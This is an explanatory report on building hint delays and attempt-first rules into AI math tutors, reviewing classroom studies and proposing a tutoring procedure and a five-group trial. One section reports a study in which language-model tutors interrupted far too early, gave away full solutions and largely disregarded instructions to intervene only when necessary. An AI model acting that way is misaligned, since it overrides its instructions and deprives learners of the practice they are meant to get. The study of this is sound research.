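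The timing of the tests doesn't seem to fully explain the results. The clearest gain came from the latest test, and the benefits of difficult practice often appear late, but students in Ates's study who judged their own work first were already ahead on their revised drafts during the course. A later test might still have changed the other results, and nobody has run one for a timed delay.

Students' opinions didn't consistently match what they learned. Students in Cao and colleagues' study preferred the version that taught them less, and those in Fischer and colleagues' study enjoyed a delay that brought no reliable gain. In Choi and colleagues' study, however, students liked hints less when a longer question came first. Designers can't assume that students will dislike a delay, or that a delay is working because students dislike it.

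### Whether extra practice is the fair comparison

The Python researchers argue that when time is short, people should spend it on more problems. Comparing reflection with extra practice makes sense for a lesson of fixed length, where every minute of reflection has to come from something else. By their figures, someone who reflects and completes 40% fewer problems does six in the time another person does ten. To learn as much overall, they would have to learn about 1.67 times as much from each problem.

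That calculation assumes that every problem teaches the same amount. If the ninth and tenth problems teach less than the first and second, as is likely once students understand the idea, they lose less by reflecting instead of solving them. Eight minutes with a new programming language is probably too short for problems to start teaching less, because almost every one introduces something new. A class that has already solved thirty similar equations might lose little by skipping a few more to discuss one mistake properly.

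Reflection also takes up a smaller share of study time when the task is long. Suppose that drafting and revising one of Ates's arguments takes three hours and that judging the draft takes another 15 minutes. A student with a fixed number of hours would then complete about 8% fewer arguments, and would have to learn only about 8% more from each to make up for the difference. The same 15 minutes is almost twice as long as the Python learners' entire session. Reflection can therefore be worthwhile on long pieces of work even if it is a poor use of time after every short exercise.

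With homework, reflection may not take time away from practice, because a student assigned ten problems will usually stop after ten. Reflection then adds study time, as it did in Singh and colleagues' course. Students still benefit from any resulting gain, but to show that reflection itself caused it, researchers would need another group that spent the extra minutes on something else useful, such as a second round of feedback, which Ates did not include.

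An attempt-first rule has an advantage over the other delays because the attempt is practice. When Ana spends a minute and a half working towards her wrong answer of 9, she solves most of an equation by herself. If she spent that time waiting for a lock to open, or explaining a mistake the tutor had already explained, she would practise one equation fewer in the lesson.

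## How to build a delay into an AI tutor

Designers of teaching software had to decide what to withhold from students long before chatbots existed. Cognitive Tutors, which follow a student through each step of an algebra or geometry problem, offer hints on request. Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who helped develop these programs, called the problem of how much help to give the "assistance dilemma" and considered it unsolved. A delay is one answer, because it gives students less help at first and more later.

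### Clicking through to the answer

Some students skip straight to the bottom-out hint, which contains the answer. LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes how they click through the earlier hints too fast to read them, study the last one for a while and then enter the answer. In one unit of a geometry tutor, hint abuse made up 36% of students' actions, or 14% if each rapid burst of clicks counts once.

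This is one form of gaming the system, which also includes typing in answers until one works. According to *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024), students who game the system tend to learn less, but they are usually frustrated and not especially likely to drift off task. Locking the hints may therefore block students who are already frustrated.

Jumping to the last hint can also be sensible. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) argue that a bottom-out hint can serve as a worked example, so a student who needs one may learn by going straight to it and working out why it is right. The clicks look the same whether the student does this or just copies the answer. Better signs include how long the student then spends on the answer and whether they can solve the next problem alone.

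By 2005, Cognitive Tutors in hundreds of schools paused before showing the bottom-out hint. In *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help*, Murray and VanLehn (2005) wrote that they knew of no research on whether such pauses worked. They gave 60 students five multi-step problems in a calculus tutor. They asked 27 students to request help only if they really needed it, warned them of a "substantial delay", and had the tutor wait 10 seconds before giving each hint they requested. The other 33 got no warning and no delay. The tutor also gave both groups unrequested hints about half the time when a student began a step or made an error.

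The students with the delay asked for help 7.4 times on average, compared with 22.8 times for the others, so the delay added only about 74 seconds in total. The groups spent about the same time on the problems and learned about the same amount. Among the 28 students with lower scores on the first test, those with the delay gained 4.9 points out of 28 and the others gained 1.8, but a gap that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.099). Students who asked for less help also did better on the final test, perhaps because students who understand the material have less reason to ask.

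Murray and VanLehn made three changes at once, so the drop in requests might have come from the warning or the request for restraint, and the 10-second delay might have added nothing. A few students also found a way to get hints without requesting them, by repeatedly selecting and cancelling a step until the tutor gave one.

Vanacore and colleagues studied a delay that closed most of these routes. Middle-school algebra students worked through 218 problems in nine half-hour sessions on ASSISTments, an online homework system. One group could request three hints per problem, the last of which gave the full solution, and could keep submitting answers until one was right. The other group worked in a test mode, with one answer per problem and no feedback until the end of each problem set, when they saw which answers were right and could go back and open the hints.

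Vanacore and colleagues wanted to know whether the delay helped students who tend to game the system. Students in test mode had little chance to do this, so the researchers couldn't identify the likely gamers from their logs. Instead, they used software to detect gaming among students with instant hints, and a statistical model to estimate which students in test mode would have done it. The results suggest that these students learned more with the delay, though it didn't remove all of their disadvantage. The finding depends on the model's estimates. Test mode also prevented repeated guessing, so the benefit may not come from the delay in hints.

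### Software that decides when to step in

A timer gives the same delay to a student who is making progress and one who is lost. A tutor that follows the student's reasoning could wait for the first and step in for the second. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models judge when to step in. One model played a student and wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Another played the teacher and read the reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send a single message.

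The teacher models sent a message on 90% of problems, on average after seeing only 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 sent one on 98% of the problems that the student model would have solved alone. On 30 brain teasers, the models stepped in 94% of the time, on average after 24% of the reasoning, while 25 people doing the same job stepped in 74% of the time, on average after 74% of the reasoning. The models also gave away the full solution in 14% of their messages, compared with 5% for people. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary didn't change the pattern much.

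When the models could read the complete reasoning and knew whether the final answer was right, they became far more selective, stepping in on 54% of problems and on fewer than 3% of those the student model had solved. This supports an attempt-first rule for a reason unrelated to effort. Once Ana has written 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and entered 9, the tutor has about as much information as the models did in this version of the test. If it had to judge after her first few symbols, it would probably interrupt too soon.

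Teo and colleagues also found that help on one problem didn't reliably improve the student model's answer to a similar one. This is weak evidence about children, because a language model playing a student doesn't get tired or bored, and it doesn't learn from practice as a person does. Early help may also have been reasonable because the model solved only 14% of the brain teasers alone. Predicting when real students need help has worked at least once. Designers of a tutor for propositional logic made such predictions from past students' data, and students who got unrequested hints at those moments did better on the final test than a comparison group.

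Simpler signs may be enough for simple tasks. *Hint Button*, a help page for the commercial mathematics program MathFactLab, explains that the button appears two seconds after each new question to discourage over-reliance. On the first five questions of a set, the program also shows a hint automatically if the student takes longer than an assigned time, such as six seconds. Two seconds might be long enough to test whether a child remembers 7 × 8, but it would be far too short for an equation.

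### Three correct answers in a row

A tutor can also give students a reason to use help well without making them wait for it. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested this idea with NUMI, a middle-school math practice program they built. Nearly 7,000 students in Hamilton County, Tennessee, used it for one class period in March 2026, and 6,327 of them took a four-question test about a week later.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to a version with or without an AI tutor. After a mistake, students without the tutor saw a worked solution, while students with it were walked through the solution step by step. Before answering, students with the tutor could press a "Help me get started" button, which offered two possible first steps, one based on a likely misconception. The button then disappeared until the student had attempted two more questions.

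Half of the students in each version had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, and a mistake reset the count. They also had to spend at least a minute on the opening video. The other half could move on when they liked.

The three-in-a-row rule got students to practise more. Without AI, it added 4.6 questions to the first exercise and raised the share of students who got three in a row right from 30% to 58%. Under this rule, the AI tutor slowed students down but seemed to help them recover from mistakes. After a mistake, students with AI got the next answer right 40% of the time, compared with 32% for those without it, but they took 8.2 minutes to reach their next correct answer, compared with 5.3 minutes. This comparison includes only students who made mistakes, and the AI changed who made them, so it is weaker evidence than the later test.

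On the later test, students who had the rule and AI scored 40.2% on the question that matched their first exercise, compared with 37.0% for students who had only the rule (p = 0.065). The two groups scored the same on a similar question about a topic they had not practised, which suggests the small gain came from the practice.

FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* presents this 3-point gain as an advantage over conventional software, but the comparison group also had to follow the three-in-a-row rule. The table shows all four groups' average scores on the two questions about practised topics and the two about unpractised ones, calculated from the averages and effects that Oreopoulos and colleagues report.

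| Version of NUMI | Practised topics (% right) | Unpractised topics (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, free to move on | 39 | 34 |
| No AI, three in a row | 37 | 32 |
| AI, free to move on | 37 | 32 |
| AI, three in a row | 39 | 33 |

Students with both features did about as well as students with neither. Students with only one scored slightly lower, though those differences could be due to chance. NUMI is therefore evidence that an AI tutor works better when students have to keep going until they succeed, but it isn't good evidence that the combination beats ordinary practice software. Oreopoulos told FutureEd that there could be better designs than the four the team tested.

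The rule also took time from later work. Of the students under it, 56% attempted the second exercise, compared with 78% of the others. An accidental delay may also have reduced the AI's benefit. Heavy use made the website slow early in the week, and the AI helped more after mistakes on Thursday and Friday, when the site ran faster. Different classes used the site on different days, so the slow responses may not explain the difference.

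### What to withhold, and until when

A tutor should hold back only the help that would do the exercise for the student, which for Ana is the solution and the next line of working. Fischer and colleagues locked the whole tutor and found no benefit, and a student who doesn't know what "coefficient" means learns little by waiting to find out. Once Ana has tried the exercise, the tutor should give explanations freely, since the students who got hints before answers in Cao and colleagues' experiment seem to have lost out by missing explanations.

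The delay should end when the student makes an attempt, not after a set time. The tutor also needs a way to end it for students who can't make one, based on signs that they are stuck. A long silence is one such sign, although a silent student may be working on paper.

The exercise should include something for the student to do during the delay. NUMI's question about two possible first steps is a good model because it takes a few seconds and makes a student who can't start think about the method. Students also need a way out of the delay that doesn't require an attempt, or they will fake one.

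### A procedure for a mathematics tutor

The following procedure applies these choices to Ana's equation, 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. All of the procedure's numbers are assumptions that a designer would have to test.

1. The equation appears with a box for working and an answer. Ana can ask what a word or symbol means at any time and get a reply immediately.
2. Help with the method opens when she enters an answer or one new line of working, right or wrong.
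3. Ordinary algebra software checks the entry, because a language model may get the equation wrong. If the answer is right, the tutor confirms it at once and offers an explanation.
4. If the answer is wrong, the tutor finds the first faulty line and asks one question about it. When Ana enters 9, it asks what the 3 outside the bracket multiplies. It could also ask her to put 9 back into the equation, which makes the left side 15 and the right side 23.
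5. After a second wrong answer, the tutor explains the faulty step. After a third, it shows the full solution with reasons. At least 10 seconds pass between hints, and the screen displays the reason for the pause. Three answers within 15 seconds count as guessing, and the tutor responds with the question in step 6.
6. If Ana enters nothing for 90 seconds, or presses a button marked "I can't start", the tutor offers two possible first steps, 3x − 12 = 2x + 5 and 3x − 4 = 2x + 5. She picks one, and the tutor explains which is right and why.
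7. After four minutes on the equation, a button offers the full solution.
8. After any full solution, Ana solves a new equation of the same kind alone. If two equations in a row end in a full solution, the tutor removes the lock and teaches with worked examples until she can solve one without help.
9. A week later, the tutor gives her 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 without help. It reports this result to her teacher, along with her practice score.

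The table lists the main thresholds, the evidence closest to each one, and a sign that it needs to change.

| Threshold | Starting value | Closest evidence | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence before the tutor offers a first step | 90 seconds | None for equations | Students were working on paper when the offer appeared |
| Gap between hints | 10 seconds | Murray and VanLehn's delay, tested along with two other changes | Students still open hints without reading them |
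| Wrong answers before the full solution | 3 | Cao and colleagues' students did worse with hints first | Students guess to reach the third |
| Time before the solution button | 4 minutes | None | Many students simply wait for it |
| New problems after a full solution | 1 | NUMI's three-in-a-row rule alone didn't raise later scores | Students solve the new problem but fail a week later |

The four-minute exit can take up more lesson time than any other threshold. Without step 8, a student who couldn't solve any of ten equations might spend 40 minutes of a 50-minute lesson waiting for solutions. With it, the lock would disappear after two solutions, or about eight minutes. A student like this needs teaching more than time to think, and a worked example is a reasonable place to start.

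Ana, who can start, would lose very little. She takes a minute and a half to reach 9 and gets a question about her mistake straight away. She has to wait only if she asks for another hint within 10 seconds of the first.

### What the rule costs

The biggest threat to a delay is that students can open another chatbot instead of waiting. NUMI and most of the classroom experiments took place under teacher supervision, so they provide little evidence about students doing homework alone. A designer can make staying more attractive by offering help soon after an attempt, and a teacher can reduce the incentive to leave by giving more weight to unaided tests than to homework answers.

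The best-known study modes in general chatbots launched without a timer or a firm rule requiring students to attempt a problem first. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025, guided students with questions and hints, but they could switch it off mid-conversation. Google's Guided Learning, released about a week later, also used questions and step-by-step explanations. Companies change these products often, but a teacher can check a current version by asking it to solve an equation and answering every question with "I don't know". If the solution appears after two or three replies, the mode has only slowed the student down. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' proof course also gave away solutions like this.

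Delays can also frustrate students, and slow hints may discourage them from asking again, as happened with visitors to compar:IA when replies were very slow. Frustration and gaming often occur together, so a lock could increase gaming among some of the students it is meant to help. In Vanacore and colleagues' study, students prone to gaming seem to have learned more with the delay, which is encouraging, but an average benefit could still hide some who gave up. The tutor should therefore log abandoned problems as well as correct answers.

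It isn't clear who would benefit most. Buçinca and colleagues found larger gains among people high in Need for Cognition, which suggests that a delay would mainly help students who already like to think. Results from Murray and VanLehn weakly suggest that it would help students who knew less at the start more, and Ates's finding weakly suggests the same for students less skilled at using feedback. These traits are distinct, because a person can know little algebra and still enjoy puzzles. The safest course is to report results separately for students who begin with low scores and to change the rule if they fall behind.

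Telling students about the delay is also better than disguising it. Buçinca and colleagues showed a message that the AI was processing the image, which was reasonable in an experiment. In a product, the same message would deceive students about why they are waiting, and it could lead them to trust the tutor too much, since people may take a slow reply for a thoughtful one. It would also miss the chance to tell students what to do with the time. "Write one line and I'll look at it" would be a better message than a spinning icon. A delay doesn't have to be secret to change behaviour. Murray and VanLehn announced theirs in advance, and their students asked for help a third as often as the others.

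### A trial that separates waiting from attempting

The procedure combines an attempt-first rule, short pauses and a way to opt out, so a successful test of all three together wouldn't show which one mattered. Scholars at Meyer and colleagues' meeting suggested using AI to vary the timing of feedback systematically, and some called for a large trial across several countries with many versions of feedback. A smaller trial could settle the main question about delay.

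Students in ordinary classes would spend 40 minutes on the same equations. The researchers would randomly assign each student to one of five groups.

| Group | When the tutor gives help | Minutes of access |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Whenever the student asks | 40 |
| Late | Only after the first 10 minutes | 30 |
| Early | Only during the first 30 minutes | 30 |
| Attempt-first | On each equation, once the student has entered an attempt | Varies |
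| Matched wait | On each equation, after the same number of seconds as for a matched attempt-first student | About the same as the matched student |

The late and early groups have the tutor for the same amount of time, so a difference between them would come from the timing. Comparing the open and early groups would show what students lose by having 10 fewer minutes of access. Fischer and colleagues' experiment couldn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of having less access. The attempt-first and matched-wait groups wait equally long, a method borrowed from Su and colleagues, so any difference between them should come from the requirement to try.

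Every group would get the same prepared hints for each equation, so that differences in the hints don't affect the comparison. This would probably understate the value of an attempt-first rule, because a tutor normally uses the attempt to find the student's mistake. A sixth group, with the same rule but with hints based on the student's own working, would show how much that adds.

All students would take an unaided test at the end of the lesson and another a week later. Like NUMI's tests, each would include topics they had practised and topics they hadn't. The later test should have at least ten questions to reduce noise. NUMI's estimate of 3 points came from a single question, and with that much noise a trial would need about 4,000 students in each group to detect such a difference reliably.

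The number of students needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two equal groups, the usual formula is n = 2 × (2.8 / d)², where n is the number of students per group and d is the effect in standard deviations. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5% significance level. An effect of 0.2 sd, about the gap between Fischer and colleagues' two AI groups, needs 392 students per group, or roughly 2,000 for five groups. An effect of 0.1 sd needs 1,568 per group, or about 7,800 in total, slightly more than took part in the NUMI trial. Testing several comparisons at once would raise these numbers somewhat.

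The researchers should also record what students do while help is locked. If students in the late group write nothing for 10 minutes and score no better than the early group, the trial would show only that an idle wait doesn't help. If they spend the wait writing out their work and still score no better, the case against the delay would be much stronger.

A classroom trial can't measure how many students would leave for another chatbot. To find out, researchers could let the same students keep using their version of the tutor for two weeks of homework, record how many problems they start and abandon, and ask them anonymously what else they used. A second unaided test after those two weeks would show whether any advantage from the lesson lasts when students can get answers elsewhere.
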